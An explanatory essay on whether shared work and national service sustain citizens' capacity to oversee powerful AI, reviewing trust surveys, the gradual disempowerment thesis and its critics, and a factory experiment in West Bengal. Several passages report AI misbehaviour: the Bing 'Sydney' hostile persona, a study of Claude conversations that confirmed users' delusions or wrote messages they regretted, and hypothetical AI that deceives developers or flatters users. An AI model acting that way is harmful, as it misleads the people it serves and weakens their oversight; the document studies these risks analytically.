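# Shared work, national service and society's capacity to oversee powerful AI

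## What is collective oversight, and why would it depend on shared work?

Collective oversight is the ability of citizens, acting together and through institutions, to find out what powerful actors do, judge it and make them change it. Suppose a city's welfare office buys software that wrongly stops people's payments. Claimants compare their letters and notice a pattern, a newspaper obtains the contract, councillors hold a hearing, and the office withdraws the software. No claimant could have done this alone, and the hearing would not have amounted to real oversight if the office had kept using the software.

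One worry about artificial intelligence is that it could erode this ability while elections, courts and newspapers carry on as before. This is part of a wider danger called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. Work matters here because it brings together people who would not otherwise meet, and because employers and states have to listen, at least a little, to people whose work they need.

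### The terms

Shared work is paid or unpaid work in which people depend on one another to get a task done. Examples include a night shift on a hospital ward and a volunteer lifeboat crew, but not a translator working alone at home. Shared work may also bring cross-cutting contact, which is regular contact between people who differ in class, ethnicity, religion, region or politics, as when a surgeon's daughter and a bus driver's son crew the same fire engine. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) surveyed American adults in June 2026 and found that work was the most common setting for face-to-face contact. In the survey, 58% met people at work at least monthly, compared with 33% at religious services and 26% in clubs. These figures count contact of any kind, including contact between people who are much alike, such as two lawyers from the same suburb.

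Generalised trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. A traveller shows it by asking an unknown passenger to watch a suitcase. It differs from trust in people one already knows. In the Marquette Law School Poll, 79% of respondents trusted the people they work with, while 34% trusted a stranger who strikes up a conversation. A job could teach someone to trust their colleagues without changing their view of strangers. Generalisation is the spread of goodwill from the people someone has met to the whole group those people belong to, or to strangers.

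The usual survey question, which the US General Social Survey has asked since 1972, offers a choice between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, 34% of Americans choose the trusting answer to that question, but 55% do so when the alternative is that most people *cannot* be trusted. Comparing figures from the two versions will therefore show a rise or fall in trust that never happened.

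Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as parliament, courts and police. A man who reports a burglary because he expects the police to investigate, but who distrusts many of his neighbours, has institutional trust but little generalised trust. For *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, asked people to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10 and counted 6 or more as trust. A public that trusted its ministers completely would have little reason to check on them, so more trust is not always better for oversight. The OECD considers some fluctuation in trust healthy because it gives institutions a reason to improve.

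Civic capacity is the set of skills, habits and organisations that let citizens vote, organise, deliberate and monitor. A tenants' association has it if the secretary knows how to request public records and the members turn up to council meetings. In the welfare example, the claimants might have shown each other their letters because they trusted one another, but somebody also had to know which committee to write to.

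### An argument with five links

The case for connecting work to oversight, and for offering national service as a remedy, runs as follows.

1. AI removes shared work by taking over tasks that people now do together.
2. Shared work supplied contact, trust and leverage. Leverage is the bargaining power people have because others need their labour, taxes, compliance or military service. A train drivers' strike is the plainest case of it.
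3. National service can replace the contact.
4. Trust and participation produce oversight.
5. Oversight prevents disempowerment.

These are five separate claims, and a person could accept any four and reject the other. Evidence for one does not by itself support the others. For instance, a study might show that conscripts from distant regions become friends, which would support the claim that service creates contact but leave open whether any of them ever attends a public meeting. There is already some reason to doubt that contact leads to this kind of participation. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans’ Trust in One Another*, found that trust is only modestly associated with attending community meetings or working with others on local problems, and they caution that cause and effect are hard to separate. Citizens who do watch a ministry closely may still fail to influence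 it if the ministry no longer needs their work or their taxes.

On this account, work supplied contact, trust and leverage, but national service directly replaces only the contact. Trust might follow from that contact. Leverage would not obviously follow from either, because employers and governments don't come to depend on people merely because those people once spent a year in service together.

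### How much trust there is now

The security researcher Michael Mazarr warned on a podcast from RAND (2026), a US research organisation, that AI could worsen the social fragmentation and lack of trust that Americans already live with. Surveys clearly show that Americans distrust their government, but the evidence on whether they trust each other is more mixed.

The share of Americans choosing "most people can be trusted" in the General Social Survey fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, as Silver and colleagues report, and a large Pew survey in 2023–24 found 34% again. The Marquette Law School Poll, which words the alternative differently, as most people can't be trusted, has also found little recent change, with between 51% and 55% giving the trusting answer every year since 2021 and 54% in 2026. However, *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an unsigned data essay from Well-Being in America, calculates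 from the General Social Survey's files that only 24.8% gave the trusting answer in 2024. Some of that drop may come from the method, because the survey changed how it interviewed people after 2018, and Pew Research Center declined to use its 2021 results for that reason.

Average trust has held steady, but it varies widely by age. In 2026, 77% of Americans born before 1960 said most people can be trusted, compared with 35% of those born in the 2000s, up from 23% in 2021. National service therefore recruits from the least trusting generation.

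Trends differ among other democracies. The table uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) to show the percentage who said most people can be trusted rather than "can't be trusted".

| Country | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 71 | 83 |
| Canada | 71 | 73 |
| Germany | 59 | 72 |
| Japan | 64 | 65 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 64 |
| United States | 53 | 55 |
| France | 50 | 44 |

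The 2020 readings date from the first months of the pandemic, which may have raised or lowered some of them. Even so, Germany and Sweden do not fit a general decline in trust across rich societies.

Trust in government is lower nearly everywhere. Across 33 OECD countries in 2025, 40% of people trusted their national government and 43% did not, and average trust had barely changed since 2023. Over those two years, trust fell in France, while in Britain it regained most of what it had lost since 2021. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans expressed trust when asked the identical question, down from 33% a year earlier. The figure was 62% in Switzerland, 57% in Norway and 50% in Canada.

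An older American survey question is whether people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. In *Public Trust in Government*, Bell (2025) reports that the share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" was 73% in 1958, 77% in 1964 and 17% in September 2025. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (2026) found it still between 17% and 20% in the period to March 2026. Much of the short-run movement is partisan. Between May 2024 and September 2025, a period that included a change of president, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. Researchers who follow young people's trust in government across an election could easily attribute the election's effect to a programme.

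The public also has little trust in the bodies that would have to oversee AI companies. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reported that average confidence in 14 American institutions was 27% in June 2026. Confidence in large technology companies was 20%, down from 32% in 2020, and confidence in Congress was 9% in the full results (Gallup, 2026). In France, the Institut de l'Entreprise's *Confiance des Français* (2026) reported that 62% trust companies and 15% trust political parties. Across the OECD, 31% of people think the political system gives people like them a say, and 32% think their government would probably refuse a corporation that wanted a policy harmful to society.

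### National service and William James

National service is a period of full-time service, military or civilian, voluntary or compulsory, usually done by young adults. Finland and South Korea conscript young men into the armed forces. Austria also conscripts men but lets them choose civilian work instead. Nigeria requires its graduates to serve a civilian year, generally outside their home state. *From Common Purpose to Common Practice* (Bennett, 2026) describes voluntary civilian schemes in the United States: the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed more than three million men during the Depression; the Peace Corps, which sends volunteers abroad; and AmeriCorps, whose members tutor children, build housing and respond to disasters. Whether service is compulsory matters for trust, because a draft can reach people who would never have signed up to meet strangers.

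The idea of civilian service for a whole generation goes back at least to the American philosopher William James's 1910 essay *The Moral Equivalent of War*. James was a pacifist, but he thought armies taught virtues that a peaceful country would lack. He proposed conscripting young men for some years of hard civilian labour in mines, on fishing boats and on the roads. Squadron's *A First Job Guarantee* quotes his hope that the sons of the "luxurious classes" would "get the childishness knocked out of them". James wanted service to build toughness and discipline, and to share hard work more fairly between rich and poor. He said little about whether men who served together would trust strangers afterwards.

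Advocates in 2026 present service as a response to AI. Squadron wants US states to guarantee every young adult a one-year public-service job as AI threatens employment. Bennett, who runs the campaign group Service Year Alliance, argues that a service year can give young people the skills and belonging that a shrinking entry-level job market no longer offers.

### How to read the studies

Bennett reports that 91% of people who have completed a service year vote regularly, compared with 64% of the general population. That gap is weak evidence of what service does, because people who volunteer for a year of public work were probably more likely to vote to begin with, and those who later answer a survey from an organisation that promotes service may be the most likely of all. To measure the effect of service itself, researchers need a comparison group that differs from the people who served only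 by luck or by some arbitrary rule.

If a state drafts men by lottery, the men it calls and the men it passes over are alike on average, so a later difference in trust between the two groups comes from the draft, apart from chance variation.

Some people called in the lottery won't serve, and some who aren't called will volunteer. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a programme, whether or not the person completes it. To get the effect of serving, researchers divide that figure by the change in the share who served as a result of assignment. If a call-up raises the share serving from 10% to 60% and raises trust by 2 percentage points, the effect of serving is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if the call-up changed trust solely through service, and the result applies to the men who served because they were called.

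Regression discontinuity relies on a cut-off. If a programme admits applicants who score 70 or more, those who scored 69 are very similar to those who scored 70, so a sudden jump in later voting at the cut-off is good evidence that the programme caused it.

When a country reforms conscription, for example by ending the draft for men born after a certain date, researchers can compare men born shortly before that date with men born shortly after it. They often also look at women of the same ages, who were not subject to the draft, to check whether something else changed at the same time.

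Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.08 SD would raise the share of people answering yes to a yes-or-no question from about 50% to 54%. American trust fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2018, or roughly 0.24 SD.

Effects also shrink at each step of a causal chain. If service raised trust by 0.1 standard deviations (SD), and each extra SD of trust raised participation by 0.2 SD, then service would raise participation through trust by 0.02 SD. If participation is measured as yes or no, that is about one extra participant for every hundred people who serve.

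## How could people lose influence over society without any single takeover?

Most research on catastrophic AI risk deals with sudden events, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or an AI system that deceives its developers and seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence more slowly, without anyone seizing control. Companies, ministries and private individuals hand tasks to AI systems because the systems do them better or more cheaply. Each decision makes sense to whoever takes it, but after enough of them people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

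*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set goals and revise them. Billions of people share that capacity through markets, cultures and governments, with no central institution that controls it all. This would make it hard for an attacker to seize, but people could still give it up gradually.

### The six claims

AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean how well a machine does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to economies and governments.

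1. Large societal systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces the labour and thought, both of these weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI will chase the rewards more effectively than people did.
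5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can worsen the others.
6. If several drift at once, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting out a government or boycotting a shop. Implicit alignment is the benefit people get because an institution cannot run without them. For example, a company that opens a mine in a remote valley might build a clinic there, without anyone voting for it, because sick miners cannot dig. If machines later do the digging, the miners can still vote, but the company no longer has that reason to fund the clinic.

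Some forms of explicit control, such as strikes, also depend on leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has seen a society without it.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn wages and spend them, so a company that wants revenue has to make things people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI might do the complex tasks as well, and then most households could no longer rely on wages for their spending power.

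Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push companies to automate. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Companies can copy an AI system if they have the computing power to run it, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social contributions and minimum wages for people and face few equivalent costs for AI. If students think a profession will disappear, they stop training for it, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate.

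Workers might get no early warning from their pay. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as more work is automated, then collapse before automation is complete.

### Culture

The argument about culture is based on the study of evolution. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out. A sect that forbade its members to grow or buy food, for example, would not last a year. This has limited how harmful a successful idea can be. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, an idea could thrive without healthy people to spread it, and that limit would weaken.

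A small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell into a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Sydney did little damage, but users posted the exchanges, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. The persona therefore spread partly through machines, and users can now get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting.

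Citizens could also come to get their news through AI. A voter who learns about a ministry only from an AI summary can judge it only as well as the summary allows.

### The state

Governments that depend on taxes from people's work have a reason to keep those people educated, productive and reasonably content. If most revenue came from the profits of AI companies, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that depend on oil revenue as existing examples of governments that need their citizens less.

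Rulers need soldiers and police, who come from the population and have relatives in it. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others remove the government. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, and could let a government break up protests before they grow. Militaries could automate even if no general wanted to stop soldiers from refusing orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders in an arms race will compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems, and that keeping the humans may come to look irresponsible.

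**Law.** Caseworkers, judges and police officers have some discretion in applying rules, and citizens can argue with these officials. AI systems already help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents. If they also drafted and interpreted statutes, the law could become too complicated for people to use without help. Someone whose welfare payments had stopped might then need one AI system to explain the rule and another to write the appeal.

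### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In this scenario, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve, but officials increasingly follow their AI systems' recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more means of expression than ever but little influence over the states around them.

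Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms. For example, AI businesses might outbid households for land and energy, or a government might treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage.

Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice than absolute disempowerment, because GDP, household income and crime figures could all improve throughout. It would also leave people with little protection against absolute disempowerment, since their comfort would depend on decisions they no longer influenced.

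### Why one system may fail to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between social systems can run in either direction, so a healthy system may not repair a failing one. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes.

Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every adult a monthly income. Households can buy food again, but they have lost the influence they had when their work funded the state, and the state has gained power over them because it can stop the payments. Similarly, a government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens can gain control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would avoid that problem but leave the state more exposed to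 whatever had been shaping their opinions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this gradual loss of human influence, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. The paper does propose ways to measure the loss.

| System | What to track |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending without human supervision |
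| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that people make; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become |
| State | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic procedures still change policy |

Their remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and redistributing it, though their own point about shifted burdens applies to this proposal. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because a country that forgoes the economic gains may fall behind one that does not. They do not propose national service.

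### Would voters notice and act?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this story leaves out the people who would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Professionals displaced by AI may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause a "social singularity", a political rupture that redirects the technology before it arrives. Tom Davidson, who has also warned about AI-enabled coups, writes in rough notes titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with AI to help them.

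The early stages of such a loss could look like success. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a sequence in which a financial firm adopts AI and beats its rivals, a politician adopts it and wins elections, and others copy them. The problems appear only later, when a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, or when an official discovers that nobody in the department understands the system well enough to change it. An employee whose wages had risen throughout would have had little reason to protest.

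Voters might also focus on the wrong problems. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that AI systems which select news for the attention it attracts will lead governments to focus on visible crises. Ministries then move analysts from long-range work to emergencies, and the people who could have forecast a slow loss of control leave. AI systems also keep applying the values that officials once wrote into them, even if the public has changed its mind. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if citizens have formal ways to contest decisions and neglected problems get a guaranteed minimum of attention. Those timelines follow from the equations Sahoo chose and have no value as forecasts. The staffing mechanism is more believable, because a ministry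 that has lost its forecasters cannot replace them in a month.

People may also notice that they are losing influence and still fail to stop it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. The more successful forms of protest, especially strikes, worked because somebody needed the protesters.

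Jedlička is right that a wholly passive public is implausible, and any forecast that relies on one should be given less weight. Whether resistance would succeed probably depends on when it comes, because people have far more bargaining power while employers and governments still need them.

### Would aligned AI protect its users?

Davidson's main objection is that the argument works only if AI is misaligned. Truthful AI advisers would tell people that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. The leaders of the main AI companies and the most powerful states should also be able to coordinate, because they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and have every reason to stay in charge. Davidson accepts that all of humanity could lose power even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused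 by misaligned AI. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence over society even while every AI system does what its own operator asks. A welfare office's AI system, for example, might serve the office faithfully, cut its costs as instructed and explain itself truthfully to the director. None of that would help a claimant whose payments have stopped. The claimant's personal AI delegate could explain what was happening and draft an excellent complaint, but it could not give the office a reason to care.

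Leaders might also lose real power and keep only their titles. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, this history is weak support for a quiet transfer, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and the threat of more, and one was executed. On the narrow question of whether everyone would lose power, including the heads of AI companies, Davidson has the better argument.

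If a few dozen executives and officials kept control and nobody else could make them change course, citizens would still have completely lost oversight. Davidson finds this version of the argument much more convincing, because economic and cultural pressures could concentrate power without anyone plotting to seize it.

The objection also assumes that people would choose AI that tells them unwelcome truths. Davidson describes a future in which most people instead buy assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and take warnings as insults.

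### What happens in real chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study looks for three ways a conversation with a chatbot could leave someone less able to run their own life. Its example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The chatbot might distort their view of reality by persuading them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressing them to rank economic need above conservation when they don't really believe that. Or it might distort their action by writing their public comment for them and getting their position wrong.

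A smaller Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. In a validation test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. The ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or does next.

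Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's belief that relatives and government agents were stalking them. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

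Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise might come from new models, a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot, and the data cannot separate these causes.

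The same ratings bear on Davidson's objection. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also rated conversations favourably when they seemed to have come away with false beliefs, but unfavourably when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, which suggests they marked down the mistakes they noticed. Anthropic trains its chatbot partly with a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, selecting answers with such a model barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. So customer demand alone may not produce aligned AI of the protective kind.

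The study provides much less evidence about society. It covers one company's product and treats each conversation in isolation. It has no comparison with people who took the same worries elsewhere, such as to a friend or a newspaper, so it cannot show that the chatbot left users worse off than the alternative. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out power. A dock worker who loses a job to automation, understands exactly why and responds in line with her own values counts as fully empowered, even if no employer or minister ever needs to listen to her again. Gradual disempowerment is about this loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between it and the disempowerment they studied, though they did not test it: if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI bends the teams' decisions away from what their human members value, then important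 work will drift from human values before AI replaces anyone.

### Does owning capital preserve influence?

Davidson's economic objection is that people own the capital, so they would receive all the income if AI did all the work and earned no wages. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among workers that anyone can copy would drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax away half of anything above that. Owners could also have AI invest on their behalf.

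Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that capital is a poor defence when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats were rich and well connected when the industrial revolution began, but they lost ground to entrepreneurs because the new fortunes came from factories. This argument is weaker as a reply to Davidson, who assumes that every owner has a superb investment adviser, because an aristocrat with such an adviser might have done better.

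A second, stronger reply is that people who live on dividends depend on the state, because their property is only worth what courts and police will enforce. Today a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage. If wages disappeared, a government that seized or heavily taxed her shares could leave her with nothing to live on.

Owning capital may well keep some people influential, but only those who own enough of it. Davidson expects a small fraction of humanity to hold most of the capital and says this points to a strong concentration of economic power. A tenant with a small pension fund would have little say over an AI company through her shares.

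### Is the mechanism specific enough?

More broadly, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the cause of change and society as passively affected by it. They describe feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process. They also expect much the same outcome everywhere, although the European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička expects different countries to take different paths, some of which may reverse.

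The best answer is that competition could push countries with different laws towards the same result if the more cautious ones fell behind. But the argument is vague about how strong that pressure would be. Davidson asks for concrete cases in which an incentive to harm people would outweigh the combined force of aligned AI, people's formal power and their wealth, and *Gradual Disempowerment* offers few. Jedlička admits that he has no complete predictive model either, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

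Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the loss of human influence into four steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, they lose meaningful influence, they lose any realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, and showing that people have delegated decisions does not establish the rest. For example, a city that lets AI schedule its buses still controls the scheduling if it can cancel the contract and keeps staff who could do the job.

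Researchers could test several of the premises. Historians can ask whether governments that needed their people less also served them worse. Economists can measure whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, and whether firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business. Political scientists can follow campaigns against particular AI systems and count how many succeed.

Two premises are harder to check. The first is that today's institutions are "fairly aligned", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, though they concede that many of these systems have no outside standard to measure alignment against. The second is that the loss of influence would be permanent, which nobody can observe in advance. The closest available evidence would be partial, such as whether a hospital or ministry that has relied on AI for five years could still do the work without it.

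## What does working together do for trust, and how much of it is AI removing?

People usually have less choice over their colleagues than over their friends, neighbourhood or church, so work might bring together people who would otherwise avoid each other. Using national surveys of Americans, Diana Mutz and Jeffery Mondak (2006) found in *The Workplace as a Context for Cross-Cutting Political Discourse* that political conversations between people who disagreed were more common at work than in neighbourhoods, places of worship or voluntary groups. People who had these conversations also knew more of the arguments for views they rejected, and were more tolerant of groups they disliked. The surveys cannot show whether the conversations or the tolerance came first, since tolerant people may be more willing to talk politics with a colleague who votes differently.

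The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund (2003), in *Working Together*, argued that work succeeds at mixing people partly because they have so little choice about it. Someone who dislikes a fellow choir member can leave the choir, but someone who dislikes a colleague usually needs the wage, so they find some way to get along. Their manager has a reason to help, because quarrels cost money, and discrimination law makes it harder for the employer to avoid the problem by hiring people who are all alike.

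Work also takes up far more time than clubs do. In *The Societal Value of Workplace Ties and the Challenge of Remote Work* (2025), Estlund cites official figures showing that American adults spent an average of 4.35 hours a day on work in 2018 and about 15 minutes on organisational, civic and religious activities. Some colleagues of different races become close friends, but Estlund thinks the much larger number of weaker friendly ties matters more to a democracy.

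On this account, the civic benefit is a by-product. Companies put people in the same building because production requires it, and workers make friends there for their own reasons. Neither considers the benefit to everyone else when deciding how much work to do from home, so they may settle on less contact than society needs. Estlund writes about remote work, not AI, but employers deciding whether to automate would overlook the same benefit. A hospital that replaces its receptionists with software will count the wages it saves but not the acquaintances the receptionists no longer make.

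The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Estlund relies on research into contact between groups, where pooled experiments usually show some reduction in prejudice, and on a survey in which white Americans with at least one black colleague showed less racial bias than those with none. She calls the effect on democracy "diffuse and incalculable" and accepts that workplaces are much less integrated than they could be.

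### How mixed are workplaces?

In *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (2024), Sahil Chinoy and Martin Koenen matched American voter records to online CVs for 34.5 million people. They found that a Democrat's or Republican's colleagues were 10% more likely to share that person's party than chance would predict. If half of someone's colleagues would share their party by chance, sorting would raise that to 55%.

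Chinoy and Koenen found that job choice could explain this political sorting. In survey experiments, the typical partisan would give up about 3% of annual pay for a similar job that fitted their politics. Workers without a party tended to shift towards the politics of a new workplace, but registered Democrats and Republicans did not, and the shift was too small to explain the sorting.

A 10% excess still leaves plenty of colleagues who vote differently, but it is harder to establish whether workplaces are more politically mixed than other settings. Legally Sociable's *Comparing neighborhood partisan segregation to workplace partisan segregation* (2025) quotes an interview in which Chinoy said there was no direct answer for every other social environment. The University of Michigan's *What our workplaces reveal about political division* describes a data project on the politics of American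 employers. The project's researchers think workplaces may be among the last places where members of the two parties regularly deal with each other. Their early results also suggest that promotion may depend partly on whether an employee shares the politics of the organisation's leaders, which would give some employees a reason to keep quiet about how they vote.

Workers are increasingly sorted into firms by pay. *Firming Up Inequality* (Song et al., 2019) examined American earnings records from 1978 to 2013 and attributed two-thirds of the growth in earnings inequality to widening gaps between firms. Those gaps widened because high earners became more likely to work at high-paying firms and with one another. A bank that once employed its own cleaners may now buy cleaning from a contractor, so the cleaner and the analyst share a building but no longer have the same employer, canteen or Christmas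 party.

Racial sorting has followed a similar pattern. Ferguson and Koning (2018), in *Firm Turnover and the Return of Racial Establishment Segregation*, used more than 40 years of data on large private workplaces in the United States. They found that people of different races became more likely to do the same jobs within a workplace, but that segregation between workplaces was greater than a generation earlier.

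Mutz and Mondak's surveys, which predate much of this research, compared work with other settings. Work can be the most politically mixed setting in most people's lives and still be less mixed than it used to be. A society that lost its workplaces would lose some contact between people with different political views, but less than it would if workplaces reflected the whole nation.

### A factory experiment in West Bengal

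A mixed workforce may not work in mixed teams. At a packaged baked goods plant in West Bengal, India, 18% of the workers were Muslim, yet about half the Hindu workers were in teams with no Muslims. Ghosh (2023), in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, used the plant to test whether the effect of mixing depends on the kind of work people do together. The published 2025 version reports the same main findings.

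Research assistants first used stopwatches on the production lines to record how many minutes out of every ten the workers in each section had to coordinate directly. The sections fell into two clear groups. Workers in "high-dependency" sections had to coordinate for nine or ten minutes. On a fast conveyor belt, for instance, each man picked up every second or third piece, and if one fell behind, the supervisor had to slow the belt for everybody. The men also had to cover for one another's breaks. In "low-dependency" sections, workers had to coordinate for an average of two minutes. In the mixing room, one man weighed the ingredients, another arranged the flour buckets and a third mixed them, and each could mostly work at his own pace.

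Ghosh then randomly assigned 586 men, 480 Hindu and 106 Muslim, to new teams. Some teams were all Hindu and others were roughly 35% to 40% Muslim. Each production line had mixed teams in either its high-dependency or its low-dependency sections, but not both. The teams stayed together for four months, from November 2019 to March 2020.

At first, lines with mixed high-dependency teams produced over 20% less than lines with mixed low-dependency teams. The gap narrowed steadily to under 1% by the end of the fourth month, and averaged about 5%. According to supervisors' daily ratings of each section, the loss came from the high-dependency teams, while mixing made little difference to performance in low-dependency ones.

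Mixed teams also had more friction. Their members were 4.2 percentage points more likely to name any given teammate as not doing his share, and 6.4 points more likely to refuse to give up break time for him. Yet in the high-dependency sections, where friction had reduced output the most, Hindu workers came to think better of Muslims. The table compares Hindus in mixed teams with Hindus in all-Hindu teams doing the same kind of task, in percentage points. The second and third rows use scales on which a middle answer counts as half.

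| Attitude at the end of the experiment | High-dependency tasks | Low-dependency tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable taking orders from Muslims | +17 | +2 |
| Comfortable communicating with Muslims | +18 | −8 |
| Prefers a mixed team in future | +17 | +2 |

The effects on all three questions are statistically significant in high-dependency tasks but not in low-dependency tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task is clear for communicating with Muslims but less clear for the other two questions.

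Ghosh attributes the pattern to what each group expected of the other. Every Muslim at the plant had worked alongside Hindus, but many Hindus had never worked alongside Muslims and assumed that they would not work as hard. These Hindus saw little point in working hard on a conveyor belt next to someone they expected to fall behind, so they eased off. The Muslim workers put in extra effort anyway, and gave up break time for Hindu teammates in particular, until the Hindus noticed and changed their minds. Teams whose Hindu members had already worked with Muslims lost little or no output, which fits this account. On this account, the Muslim minority also made most of the effort needed to win over the Hindu majority.

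Hindus and Muslims worked in the same room for four months in both kinds of mixed team, and workers in each spent similar amounts of time chatting. Attitudes changed only among those who had to coordinate continuously, so proximity alone does not seem to have been enough. Interdependence is the most likely reason, but Ghosh could not isolate it completely because high-dependency workers also stood closer together and had more monotonous jobs. Ghosh randomised the teams but not the tasks, although the firm filled vacancies from a queue rather than letting workers pick their sections.

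The result covers men at a single plant, surveyed by telephone in April and May 2020, soon after the experiment ended. The questions were about Muslims, mostly as colleagues. A Hindu worker now happy to take orders from a Muslim supervisor might trust strangers no more than before. Events outside the factory mattered too. After India passed a citizenship law that critics considered anti-Muslim, and riots followed in Delhi, mixing began to reduce output even in the low-dependency sections.

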